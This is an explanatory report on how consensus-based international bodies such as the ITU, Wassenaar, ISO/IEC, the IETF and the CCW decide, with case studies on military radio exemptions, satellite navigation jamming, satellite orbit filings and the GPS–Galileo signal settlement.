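# How consensus-based international bodies have handled technologies with military and security stakes

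## What is a consensus-based international body, and how does it decide?

A consensus-based international body is an organisation, treaty conference or informal group that normally adopts a text only when no member formally objects. Governments have negotiated over technologies with military value since at least 1906, when delegates met in Berlin to draft the first radio convention, and they have done much of that work in such bodies.

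Five consensus-based bodies recur throughout this subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that divides the radio spectrum and satellite orbits among countries. It reports having 194 member states and more than 1,000 "Sector Members", which are companies, universities and other organisations that take part in its work. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two Geneva organisations that write technical standards under a shared rulebook, so this report counts them as one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers who write the protocols on which the internet runs. The Convention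 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its parties consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2014.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same questions as radio or encryption did, because the same model can serve a hospital and an army, and rival governments are building it or want it. A state that seeks international standards for it must choose a body, and that choice determines the decision rule, the type of text and the position on armed forces.

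### Regulations, standards and control lists

What a body can achieve depends first on what kind of text it writes.

A regulation binds states under international law, but the obligation rests on their consent. The ITU describes its Radio Regulations, which set out how countries may use each frequency band, as a "binding international treaty". Under Article 54 of the ITU's Constitution, a revision of the Regulations takes effect only for member states that have notified their agreement to it. A state that signs a revision applies it provisionally, unless it objected when signing, and counts as having agreed if it has not responded after 36 months. It can also enter a reservation, a formal statement that it will not apply a given provision. The CCW's protocols, each on a different class of weapon, likewise bind only the states that join them.

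A standard is an agreed technical specification, voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes it binding. ISO, IEC and the IETF publish standards, as does the ITU, which calls its own "Recommendations". Manufacturers mostly follow standards because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. Standards can also gain legal weight indirectly. According to the current ISO/IEC rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and governments writing product rules are generally expected to start from them.

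Governments keep some control over certain voluntary texts. *Alternative approval process for new and revised ITU-T Recommendations* (2020), a draft from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, sets out a procedure in which the ITU's standardization sector uses a streamlined process for most Recommendations. Any with "policy or regulatory implications" must go through an older process that includes a formal consultation of member states. For Recommendations on radio, a study group adopts each draft and the ITU's member states then approve it.

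A control list is a catalogue of goods, software and technology whose export needs a government licence. Wassenaar maintains two: a Munitions List with 22 main entries, from tanks to military satellites, and a dual-use list whose nine categories include electronics, computers and information security. Neither has legal force of its own. Each member writes the entries into its national law, and its officials decide whether to license each shipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement calls that decision the "sole responsibility" of each state. A company that ships a listed item without a licence therefore breaks national law, such as Germany's or Japan's. Members report to one another every six months on their arms transfers outside the group, and on certain dual-use transfers and refusals. But the Arrangement is a voluntary association without a treaty, and it has "no formal mechanism to enforce compliance",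 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

### A veto for every member: Wassenaar and the CCW

Under Wassenaar's rules, "All Plenary decisions are taken by consensus." The Plenary, which brings together all 42 members, normally meets once a year in December, after an Experts Group has reviewed proposed changes to the control lists. Any one member can block the addition or removal of an item. Admitting a new member also requires consensus. India became the 42nd member in 2017, and China is not a member.

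The consensus rule delayed the group's start. The inaugural Plenary opened in Vienna in April 1996 but could not settle every issue, so it adjourned until July, when the 33 founding members agreed on the basic document. Russia, one of those members, has used its position in recent years to block new controls.

NTI's profile lists "the absence of a veto" over list revisions as a difference between Wassenaar and its Cold War predecessor COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports to communist states until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with Wassenaar's own account, and with NTI's entry for 2024, which mentions national action on quantum computing after members failed to reach consensus. NTI is more likely referring to national discretion. A member can block a change to the common list, but it cannot make another member apply the list strictly or stop that member from adding its own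 controls.

When Wassenaar members cannot agree on a change, the existing control lists stay in force. The 2019 lists also remained in force when members cancelled all their 2020 meetings because of COVID-19. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders may struggle to learn who objected to what.

The CCW's consensus rule does not contain the word "consensus". Under Article 8 of the Convention, parties adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus. The conference rules refer back to the same article. Under Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention".

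Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued in a 2011 guest post for Disarmament Insight that a new protocol needs consensus but that not every lesser decision does. At the time, the parties were split between two rival drafts on cluster munitions. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980, and they let the Convention pass without a vote only because the conference had few disagreements about its content, not because they had accepted the rule. On this view, the parties could vote on questions such as which draft to work from, and even having the option would help because it "concentrates the minds of negotiators".

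The parties instructed their expert group on autonomous weapons to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Under that wording, the veto applies to the preparatory work as well as the final treaty text. This has affected the group's work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2020 session ended without a substantive report, and in 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its own discussions.

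In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW parties' annual meeting only if the others restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, called this taking the conference hostage. Varella was writing for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group with an obvious stake in observers' access, but the events show that a single party can block even procedural decisions. Deadlock is also more serious in the CCW than at Wassenaar, because if the parties fail to agree on a new weapon, they have no earlier list to fall back on, only the general law of war.

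### Consensus by habit, with a vote in reserve: the ITU

The ITU makes its treaties at large conferences. A Plenipotentiary Conference meets every four years to settle strategy, budget and leadership, and a world radiocommunication conference meets every three to four years to revise the Radio Regulations. According to ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?*, a guide for people following a conference, "almost all decisions are reached by consensus".

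Delegates reach agreement in stages. They put square brackets around disputed wording and carry on with the rest. Stable text goes to the plenary as a "blue document" for a first reading, then as a "pink document" for a second, and any delegation can object at either point. To avoid a vote, a chair may "sound out the room" by testing opinion informally. Text that passes the second reading goes into the Final Acts, which delegations sign.

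If ITU members cannot reach consensus, they can vote. Each member state has one vote but loses it if it falls too far behind on its dues; when the ITU wrote its guide, 17 of 193 members could not vote. The ITU's *General Rules* define a majority as "more than half the delegations present and voting". Abstentions do not count towards it, a tie defeats the proposal, and five delegations can demand a secret ballot. Amending the Constitution takes a larger majority, two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote. If there are 150 such delegations, an amendment needs 100 votes, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

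Votes on treaty text are rare, but *ITUの会議規則* (津川, 2014), a Japanese article on the ITU's conference rules by a standards manager at the telecoms company KDDI, describes one at a December 2012 conference in Dubai. The conference was revising the International Telecommunication Regulations, the ITU's other binding treaty, when African states proposed adding a line to the preamble on states' right of access to telecommunication services. European countries and Canada objected, and Iran raised a point of order and asked for a vote. Delegates voted 93 to 0, with 16 abstentions, to close the debate, then 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to adopt the proposal. The chair declared the whole revised treaty adopted, although delegates had voted on only this one addition to its text.

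The majority got its text adopted, but the United States, Canada and most European states declined to sign, and under Article 54 the new version did not bind them. An ITU vote can therefore break a deadlock over wording, but it can't create an obligation for the losing side. Under Article 48 of the Constitution, states also keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", subject to some softer duties.

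### Consensus, then a count: ISO and IEC

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one per country in each organisation. Some are part of government and others, such as the American National Standards Institute, are private. Committees draft the standards, and the national bodies that take an active part in a committee are called its P-members (P for participating).

To start a project, two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts. A working group drafts the text, and the committee comments on successive versions until the chair judges that consensus exists. Under the rulebook, consensus means general agreement and the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned, but it "need not imply unanimity". If a delegation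 keeps objecting, the committee's leaders first assess whether it represents an important part of those interests. If it doesn't, they record the objection and move on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve the problem. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", but the objector can appeal.

Every national body, whether or not it is active in the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on the draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments.

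If 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, a draft with 22 votes in favour and eight against fails. It meets the two-thirds requirement, but eight is more than a quarter of 30. If ten other national bodies also vote, all in favour, the draft can survive ten objections from P-members, because ten is exactly a quarter of 40 and the remaining 20 P-members make up two-thirds of their group. Blocking a standard therefore takes a coalition, and the size needed depends on how many others vote.

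### Rough consensus: the IETF

The IETF has no member states and no formal members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, so there is no defined group of voters. Its guiding principle, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Dave Clark. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of rough consensus, which exists "when all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated". Resnick writes that full agreement would be preferable, but requiring it would let "a single intransigent person" halt the work by repeating "No!"

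In practice, the chair of a working group looks for objections rather than support. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with format A, which brings out real technical problems, because asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. The group must then examine each problem. If it understands the objection and decides, with reasons, that fixing the problem isn't worthwhile, the chair can declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, and the objector can appeal. At meetings, a chair may ask each side to hum, to gauge opinion without a vote count.

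Rough consensus depends little on numbers. A hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus if nobody has answered the objections, and Resnick argues that even five in favour and a hundred against might qualify. Working groups have not always met this ideal, and Resnick wrote the document partly because they had drifted into something close to voting. Under this approach, a government has no seat from which to object. It can send engineers or pay for them, but they have to win the argument like anyone else.

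### The five bodies compared

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Legal force of its texts | Military uses | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states; companies and others take part without a treaty vote | Consensus by habit; majority vote available; two-thirds to amend the Constitution | Radio Regulations bind consenting states; Recommendations are voluntary | Military radio largely exempt under Article 48 | Negotiation, then arbitration; no fines or sanctions |
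| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Consensus; one objection blocks | None directly; members put the control lists into national law | Exports of arms and dual-use goods are the target; members' own forces are unaffected | National licensing and customs law; reports among members |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, one per country in each organisation | No sustained opposition, then a ballot: two-thirds of P-members in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes a standard binding | No special regime; armed forces may adopt a standard or ignore it | Markets, contracts and national regulators |
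| IETF | None; individuals take part | Rough consensus, as the chair judges it; open to appeal | Voluntary | No special regime | None beyond the need for products to work together |
| CCW | More than 120 states | Consensus in practice; one objection blocks | Protocols bind the states that join them | Weapons are the subject | Each state's own law; no inspectorate |

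## How did states agree on radio rules while leaving their armed forces free?

The first radio treaty grew out of a commercial dispute. Around 1900, Guglielmo Marconi's company, the leading firm in wireless telegraphy, leased radio sets to shipowners and supplied the operators. Except in an emergency, it forbade them to exchange messages with stations that used a rival's equipment. The company argued that it had paid for the shore stations and that open access would let competitors use them without building any. German officials saw a British monopoly forming over communication at sea. In 1902 the emperor's brother, Prince Heinrich, sailed home from the United States on a liner with German equipment, and Marconi stations would not take the ship's messages. Germany invited the other powers to Berlin the next year.

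### Two conferences in Berlin

Many of the delegates to the 1903 conference were military officers. ITU's *Wireless Telegraph Conference*, an English record of the meeting, lists the chief of Spain's military balloon squadron, the general who ran the US military telegraph service and several French officers alongside officials from ministries of commerce.

The delegates drafted a protocol as the basis for a later treaty. Its core rule required coast stations to handle a ship's telegrams whatever make of set the ship carried. Britain and Italy resisted because both had commitments to Marconi. In its reservations to the protocol, reproduced at earlyradiohistory.us (1903), Italy said it could not promise to publish technical details because its agreements with Marconi obliged it to keep the installations secret. On another article, it offered only to seek changes to those agreements.

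The full conference met in the autumn of 1906. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), a dispatch from the US embassy in Berlin, listed 27 participating countries, from Germany and Britain to Persia and Uruguay. Their convention, reprinted in English in *Convention Adopted by Second International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1906* (Howeth, 1963), required coast stations and ships to communicate with each other.

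The drafters relaxed the rule to keep the reluctant states in. A government could exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same area that served everyone. A separate agreement, which Britain and Italy did not join, extended the rule to messages between ships. Italy also postponed its ratification of the convention until its Marconi contracts expired or Marconi agreed to release it. Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908, according to FCDO's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909), the British government's treaty text. The convention took effect the next day.

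Armed forces received a much broader concession. The convention covered stations open to public correspondence between ship and shore, and Article 21 left governments free to run all other stations as they chose, explicitly including naval and military ones. Those stations only had to avoid disturbing other stations as far as possible and give absolute priority to distress calls from ships. A warship that carried public telegrams had to follow the ordinary rules for that traffic.

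By the 1920s broadcasting and long-distance shortwave had crowded the spectrum. In 1927 a conference in Washington adopted the first broad table dividing frequencies among services such as shipping, broadcasting and fixed links. Governments could still assign any frequency to a station if it caused no interference abroad. They also kept their freedom over military stations, though these now had to follow the frequency rules as far as practicable.

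### Article 48, paragraph by paragraph

The clause survives as Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, in three short paragraphs. The first gives member states their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. It does not define these installations, and it applies in peacetime as well as in war.

The next paragraph limits that freedom. Military installations must, "so far as possible", observe the rules on helping those in distress and on preventing harmful interference. The ITU uses "harmful interference" to mean a transmission that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades or interrupts another lawful radio service. Military installations must also, so far as possible, use the frequencies and types of emission that the Radio Regulations prescribe for the kind of service they perform. In practice, each state judges what is possible for its own forces. The 1906 duty to help those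 in distress was absolute, but it is now qualified in the same way as the other rules.

Under the last paragraph, a military station that takes part in public correspondence or another service governed by the Regulations must in general follow the rules of that service. For example, an air force transport that talks to civil air traffic control uses civil channels and follows civil procedures.

Article 45 of the same Constitution, however, requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to operate without causing harmful interference to other members' services. A government defending a military transmitter can argue that the specific exemption overrides this general duty. A neighbouring government can answer that Article 45 already covers military stations, and that "so far as possible" excuses unavoidable interference but not jamming.

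States have also used Article 48 to hold on to satellite frequencies, a use its drafters can hardly have had in mind. A state gains international recognition and protection for a frequency by recording it in the Master International Frequency Register, the ITU's database of frequency assignments, but it must bring a satellite's frequencies into use by a deadline or lose them. The Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent radio staff in Geneva, checks whether the frequencies are in use. The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of elected experts that reviews the Bureau's work, reported to the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference that some governments had invoked Article 48 only after the Bureau opened an investigation, which stopped the inquiry and preserved their place in the Register. Others had invoked it for frequencies that no military installation used. The Board considered it incompatible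 with the Constitution to invoke the article solely to block an investigation.

The conference responded in Bucharest in October 2022, when delegates agreed on how to handle possible abuses, according to the Romanian news agency Agerpres (2022). Under ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023), a state must say explicitly when it invokes Article 48 and must use the frequencies concerned for military installations. If that use ends, it must withdraw the invocation, and the ordinary rules then apply. States that had invoked the article earlier had until 20 November 2023 to withdraw without having to supply further information.

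If the Bureau suspects misuse, it may ask the state for clarification and must give its reasons. A disagreement goes to the Board, which may decide that the ordinary rules apply. The state can then appeal to the next world radiocommunication conference. An appeal suspends the Board's decision until the conference rules, which can take several years. A government also need not hand over anything that might harm its defence installations, so the Board may have to judge a claim of military use without seeing the evidence. The resolution's preamble starts from the assumption that states invoke the article with integrity.

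### How an interference complaint travels

Article 15 of ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2024) sets out a separate procedure for harmful interference. The two states concerned first try to settle the matter themselves, and it goes to a higher level only if they fail.

1. The state whose service suffers traces the signal. If it can't find the source, it can ask the Bureau for help, and the Bureau asks other countries to take measurements.
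2. It writes to the radio authority of the country where the signal originates. That authority must acknowledge the report by the quickest means available, though an acknowledgement does not admit responsibility. If the interference affects a safety service, it must investigate promptly, take any necessary action and reply.
3. If direct contact fails, the complaining state sends the file to the Bureau, which writes to the other side, offers technical help and convenes meetings.
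4. The Bureau reports to the Radio Regulations Board, or the state submits the case itself. The Board's 12 members sit as individuals and take no part in decisions that directly concern their own countries. They aim for unanimity, but a two-thirds majority is enough.
5. A state that rejects the Board's decision can take it to the next world radiocommunication conference.

Under the Board's decision rule, no state can veto a finding against itself. But the Board has no inspectors and cannot fine a state or switch off a transmitter. It can publish its conclusions, remind a government of its duties, urge it to act and ask the Bureau to arrange talks. In July 2026 it repeated that it could not suspend the frequencies of a satellite system whose sponsoring state ignores the rules on unauthorised ground terminals, a question that Iran had raised over Starlink. A state could in theory go to arbitration,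 but arbitration is compulsory only between members that have joined a separate protocol.

### The test: jamming from 2024 to 2026

Navigation satellites such as those of GPS orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A modest transmitter on the same frequencies can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that a receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). Aircraft and ships navigate by these signals, and telecommunication networks use them to keep time. The Radio Regulations forbid all stations to transmit superfluous or misleading signals, so both practices break an express rule.

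The Board considered interference with satellite navigation at six successive meetings between November 2024 and July 2026. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a web page the Bureau created on the Board's instructions to make the cases public, sets out most of the decisions. In November 2024 the Board noted "with grave concern" the growing number of cases affecting aviation and shipping. By March 2025 it was dealing with cases in the Middle East, the Baltic Sea and the Korean Peninsula. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had complained about Russia, and measurements placed the source of the interference inside Russian territory. The Board urged Russia to act and to answer its neighbours.

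On 17 March 2025 the heads of the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization issued a joint statement calling on all parties to protect satellite navigation. Four months later the Board noted that the interference had continued despite the statement. It had spread to a larger area in the Baltic, and Finland and Lithuania were now reporting interference with mobile phone networks too. Some governments had received no answer from Russia, and others had received only an acknowledgement.

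The Board was unusually blunt in its July 2025 decision. It recorded that Russia was deliberately causing the interference to protect its own infrastructure, and said that a war between two countries could not justify endangering the lives and critical infrastructure of countries not party to it. The Board's decisions on the Baltic cite Article 45 and a list of safety rules, and do not treat Article 48 as a defence.

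Russia and Lithuania held a coordination meeting in March 2026, but the complaints continued. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the record of the Board's July meeting, notes that Lithuania reported regular jamming and spoofing, as well as persistent interference with phone networks near the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and said Russia had not replied to its reports. The Board again urged Russia to prevent such transmissions and to respond.

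Reports of interference in the region continued in summer 2026. In June, Lithuanian officials estimated that Russia could spoof GPS up to 450 kilometres from Kaliningrad, according to nra.lv's *Krievija var viltot GPS signālus dziļāk Eiropā, nekā domāts* (2026), a Latvian news report citing Reuters. The same month, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) described hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace. In late August, Parsonson (2026) reported in *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast* that Poland's Institute of Telecommunications had recorded major disruption there on 63% of days that month.

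Two more large waves of GPS jamming hit northern Europe in November. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to climb away from its approach to Kuopio and land from another direction. A Danish naval officer attributed the interference over Stockholm mostly to Russia, while an analyst thought it came from a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. Both could be right, since the ship could be Russian. But a complaint must go to the state responsible for the transmitter, and when a ship hides its identity, the complaining state does not know which state that is.

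The complaints about satellites followed a similar course. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, noted that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had reported repeated interference with satellites that serve Europe, and in mid-2024 the Board called on Russia to stop. In January 2025 the same publication wrote that the ITU was confronting "the limits to its power". By November 2025, more than a year after the first complaints, delegations from France, Russia and Sweden had met, and the Bureau had a report of their talks to put before the Board.

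The case of Israel ended differently. Jordan complained in 2024 about interference from sources west of its border, and Egypt joined the complaint in early 2025. Israel at first found no source on its territory that matched the descriptions. After the Bureau brought the three governments together in July 2025, Israel agreed to jam only against an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical national infrastructure, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. In November 2025, with no new complaints since the meetings, the Board declared the cases resolved. Israel could still jam within these limits, which are about as close as anyone has come to putting a number on "so far as possible".

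### Did the exemption buy agreement or empty the rules?

The case for exempting military stations begins with the 1903 negotiations, where many delegations included officers whose armed forces were buying radio for themselves. Governments that would not give up a contract with Marconi for the sake of common rules were unlikely to accept those rules for their naval stations. This evidence is circumstantial because it comes from how states behaved over commercial stations, not from a recorded threat to walk out over military ones. But nearly every country has since joined the ITU, and in more than a century no revision has removed the military clause. Drafters of recent AI instruments have made a similar concession by excluding defence or national security.

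Armed forces need channels free of interference too, and even with the exemption, paragraph two gives neighbours a legal basis for complaint. If the treaty had excluded military radio altogether, Jordan would have had much less to cite against Israel.

However, the exemption is widest where interference can do the most harm. A military jammer, unlike a badly tuned broadcaster, can leave an airliner without its position on approach. Yet the state that runs the transmitter judges its own conduct and decides what evidence outsiders may see. The exemption also affects how newer texts are interpreted. After the 2023 radio conference adopted a resolution on protecting satellite navigation, the Board advised that one of the resolution's central provisions should be understood in the context of Article 48, as well as Articles 45 and 47. The abuse of the Register also shows that a clause written for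 navies could protect filings with no military use.

A dispute with no military element complicates that argument. Italian FM radio stations have long interfered with those of neighbouring countries, in breach of a regional frequency plan. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed with Italy's lack of progress and again urged it to shut down the stations it had not coordinated with its neighbours. Article 48 does not apply to this dispute, and the Board had the same tools against Italy as against Russia. Repealing the exemption would remove a legal excuse and might force some disclosure, but it would not give the Board any means of enforcement, so it would do little to stop a government that wants to go on interfering.

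States comply mainly because they want the same protection for their own signals, a motive that weakens in wartime but does not disappear. At the July 2026 meeting where the Board heard Lithuania's complaint, Russia complained that transmissions from Ukraine had been disrupting Yamal 402, a satellite that carries Russian television and civil communications. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with Article 45, which it had been citing to Russia for more than a year.

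## How have conflicts over satellites been settled, and which have not?

Russia could complain about the jamming of Yamal 402 because it had registered the satellite's frequencies with the ITU. Governments must register a satellite to get protection for it, and most satellite disputes since the 1970s have concerned either who holds a registration or what a registered satellite may send into another country. States have settled several disputes over registration and sharing, usually by agreeing on a number. They have made far less progress on disputes in which a government objects to signals reaching its population.

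### How a state secures an orbit and a frequency

A company that wants satellite frequencies must have a government file with the ITU on its behalf, and that government is then responsible to the ITU for how the satellites operate. The government sends the Radiocommunication Bureau a description of the planned system that gives its orbits, number of satellites, frequency bands and signal strength. The Bureau publishes the description so that other governments can check whether the new system might interfere with their own.

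ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* lists the next steps as coordination, notification and recording. In coordination, the newcomer seeks agreement with governments that filed earlier and whose systems might suffer interference. Engineers on both sides calculate the interference and trade concessions, such as lower power, a narrower beam or a split of the band. The date the Bureau receives a filing matters a great deal because the later filer has to adapt to the earlier one.

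The government then notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies. The Bureau checks them against the Radio Regulations and records them in the Master Register. A government that has not reached agreement with one earlier filer can still ask for an entry, but it must end any harmful interference its satellites cause to that filer's system. The government also has to put its system into use within seven years of filing, or the claim lapses.

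### Why "paper satellites" arose

Under these rules, a government could gain priority by filing documents and hold it for years without building anything. Engineers call such a filing a paper satellite. It costs little to file, and every later applicant has to coordinate with it as though it were real. The holder can also sell access to its place in the queue.

The best-known case is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom that owned no satellites. In 1988 it filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays above one spot on Earth. Intelsat, the international consortium that then ran most satellite telephone links, objected, and Tonga settled for six positions, which it leased to foreign operators. In 1997 ITU members cut the time limit for bringing a filed satellite into use from as much as nine years to seven. They also required governments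 to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider.

Those reforms suited single satellites better than constellations, which need hundreds or thousands of satellites in low orbits to give continuous coverage. *A milestone approach for NGSO systems* (Zhang, 2022), presented at a training seminar, explains that a constellation of any size could meet the seven-year limit with one satellite in one of its planned orbital planes. In the Bureau's entry for SPACEWAY, a Chinese system, ITU staff recorded a pass with one satellite in orbit out of 72 notified in one frequency band.

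Preparatory studies for the 2019 world radiocommunication conference recommended keeping the one-satellite test and adding later checks, according to US conference papers published by the FCC, the US communications regulator. Delegates agreed and set three milestones for the main commercial bands. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, half after five years and all after seven.

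### One constellation, worked through

Guowang is a state-led Chinese broadband network. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*, from a German institute that studies China, connects such projects to the war in Ukraine, where Starlink's value led the Chinese military to study low orbit closely. CircleID dates the filing to September 2020 and gives its two parts as GW-A59, with 6,080 satellites, and GW-2, with 6,912. The rules then produce these deadlines:

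| Deadline | Test | GW-A59 | GW-2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | One satellite in one plane | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| September 2029 | 10% | 608 | 691 | 1,299 |
| September 2032 | 50% | 3,040 | 3,456 | 6,496 |
| September 2034 | 100% | 6,080 | 6,912 | 12,992 |

The 2032 date matches the one GovExec (2025) gave for half the constellation. China launched the first ten satellites in December 2024 and had 163 sixteen months later, according to Kruczek in *Guowang's First Ten*. That is about ten a month. From that point, it would need to launch about 28 a month to reach 1,299 by September 2029. It would then need roughly 144 a month to meet the 2032 deadline and 270 a month to meet the last one, not counting replacements for any that fail.

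A government that misses a milestone keeps its filing but has to shrink it to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the 10% check, twice the number at the 50% check, and the actual number at the end. If China had only 400 GW-A59 satellites in orbit in September 2029, the filing would fall from 6,080 to 4,000.

The Radio Regulations Board can also extend a deadline. In October 2026 Open Cosmos, a British satellite company, asked for one more year after missing its milestones, according to SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026). By early November the company had received the extension, but with a constellation half the size, according to Space Intel Report.

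However, the milestones do not constrain filings during their first nine years, and operators still have an incentive to file early and for many satellites. In December 2025 the Bureau received Chinese filings for about 200,000 satellites, and a competing operator then announced that it would file for a million. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* describes the Chinese filings as claims on limited spectrum and orbits, with no guarantee that anyone will build all the satellites.

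### The argument over fees

Filing fees pay for the engineers who process the claims, and they might discourage speculation. In spring 2026 the ITU Council, the group of member states that oversees the organisation between plenipotentiary conferences, considered a new way of setting the fees but could not agree.

The problem was partly a shortage of money and staff. Fees have not covered the cost of processing filings since 2021, so members' ordinary contributions have made up the difference, according to a staff proposal to the Council (ITU, 2026). The secretariat calculates that filings occupy the equivalent of 62.6 full-time staff out of 750 (ITU, 2026). ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) describes an unprecedented backlog, with one type of filing waiting about three times as long as the four months the Radio Regulations allow.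 The Bureau's director told the Council that it had staff for an era of one satellite per filing but was now receiving filings for tens of thousands.

Members disagreed about what an earlier resolution meant by "full cost recovery". The secretariat wanted operators to pay a share of overheads such as buildings and human resources. The United States opposed the secretariat's method in *Comments and proposals on satellite network filings draft methodology* (2026) and wanted members to define the phrase before agreeing on any formula. Russia, Armenia and Belarus proposed moving all overheads to the regular budget. Argentina suggested capping them at 30% of direct costs.

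Members also disagreed over free filings. Each member state is entitled to one a year, and the secretariat offered two ways to restrict this, either limiting it to the state's cheapest filing or reserving it for poorer and landlocked countries, small islands and economies in transition. Several members regarded the entitlement as an equal right of all states and opposed any restriction. One councillor complained that developing countries often used their free filings to help developed ones.

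The Council's committee told its working group to continue its discussions and take account of the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which closed on 27 November 2026, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). Under the secretariat's timetable, the Council is due to decide on fees at its 2027 session.

Until then the existing fee scale applies. Under it, countries that will never own a constellation help pay for processing other countries' filings, so the governments with the most ambitious operators lose little by waiting. Even full cost recovery would probably not end speculative filing, since the fee covers office work and is tiny compared with the price of a constellation, but it would do more to clear the backlog.

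### GPS and Galileo: one dispute, two settlements

GPS is an American military system that civilians use for free. By the late 1990s European governments wanted a satellite navigation system under their own civilian control, which they named Galileo. The plan raised two questions, which states answered in different forums. One was how several systems could share the same frequencies, and the other was what would happen to them in a war.

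**Sharing the spectrum.** Both sides wanted to use the band between 1164 and 1215 MHz for new civil signals. Airliners already used it to measure their distance from ground beacons, by sending a pulse and timing the beacon's reply. Several navigation systems together might drown out the beacons, though one alone probably would not.

The ITU's 2000 conference in Istanbul opened the band to navigation satellites under a provisional limit, and its 2003 conference in Geneva set the final one. In any 1 MHz of the band, the combined signal from all the systems, as an aircraft's antenna would receive it, must not exceed −121.5 decibels relative to one watt per square metre (about 0.7 trillionths of a watt per square metre).

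Because a combined limit doesn't set each country's share, the 2003 conference required governments with navigation systems to hold regular consultation meetings, where they add up the signals and agree on adjustments if the total comes too close to the limit. Only systems with binding contracts for building and launching satellites count, so no government can reserve a share for satellites it has only planned.

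GPS and Galileo both transmit around 1575.42 MHz. The United States was preparing the M-code, a new encrypted signal for its armed forces, around that frequency. European governments planned their own encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for police, emergency services and potentially armed forces, and some early designs put its energy in the same part of the band as the M-code.

The two signals could have coexisted in peacetime, but the Pentagon was concerned about jamming in a war. It wanted to block satellite navigation for an enemy in a limited area while its own troops continued to use the M-code. If an enemy used a Galileo signal that overlapped the M-code, American forces could not jam one without jamming the other. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, warned European defence ministers about this in December 2001, but European governments approved Galileo the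 following March.

The United States and the European Union settled their dispute over Galileo's signals in an agreement signed in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The military M-code on GPS concentrates its power about 10 MHz on either side of the centre of the band, and the agreement moved the power of Galileo's secure signal to about 15 MHz from the centre. Europe also accepted a narrower design for Galileo's open signal, because a wider one would have spilled into the M-code. The United States agreed to broadcast a compatible civil signal from future GPS satellites, so that a single cheap receiver could use both systems.

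The beacon problem belonged in the ITU because it affected every country with an airport, and because any future Russian, Chinese or Indian system would add to the total interference. An agreement between the United States and the European Union could not have bound those other countries. The limit also concerned harmful interference, which the ITU exists to prevent, and any government could check the calculation.

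The ITU was poorly suited to settling the overlap on all these counts. Neither signal would have interfered harmfully with the other, and no ITU rule entitles a state to jam an opponent's signals easily. The dispute also involved classified signal designs and war plans, which the United States would hardly have shared with more than 180 governments. Most of the European governments were its NATO allies, and both sides had leverage, since Europe could go ahead without American approval and the United States could make Galileo much more useful to civilians by matching its signal.

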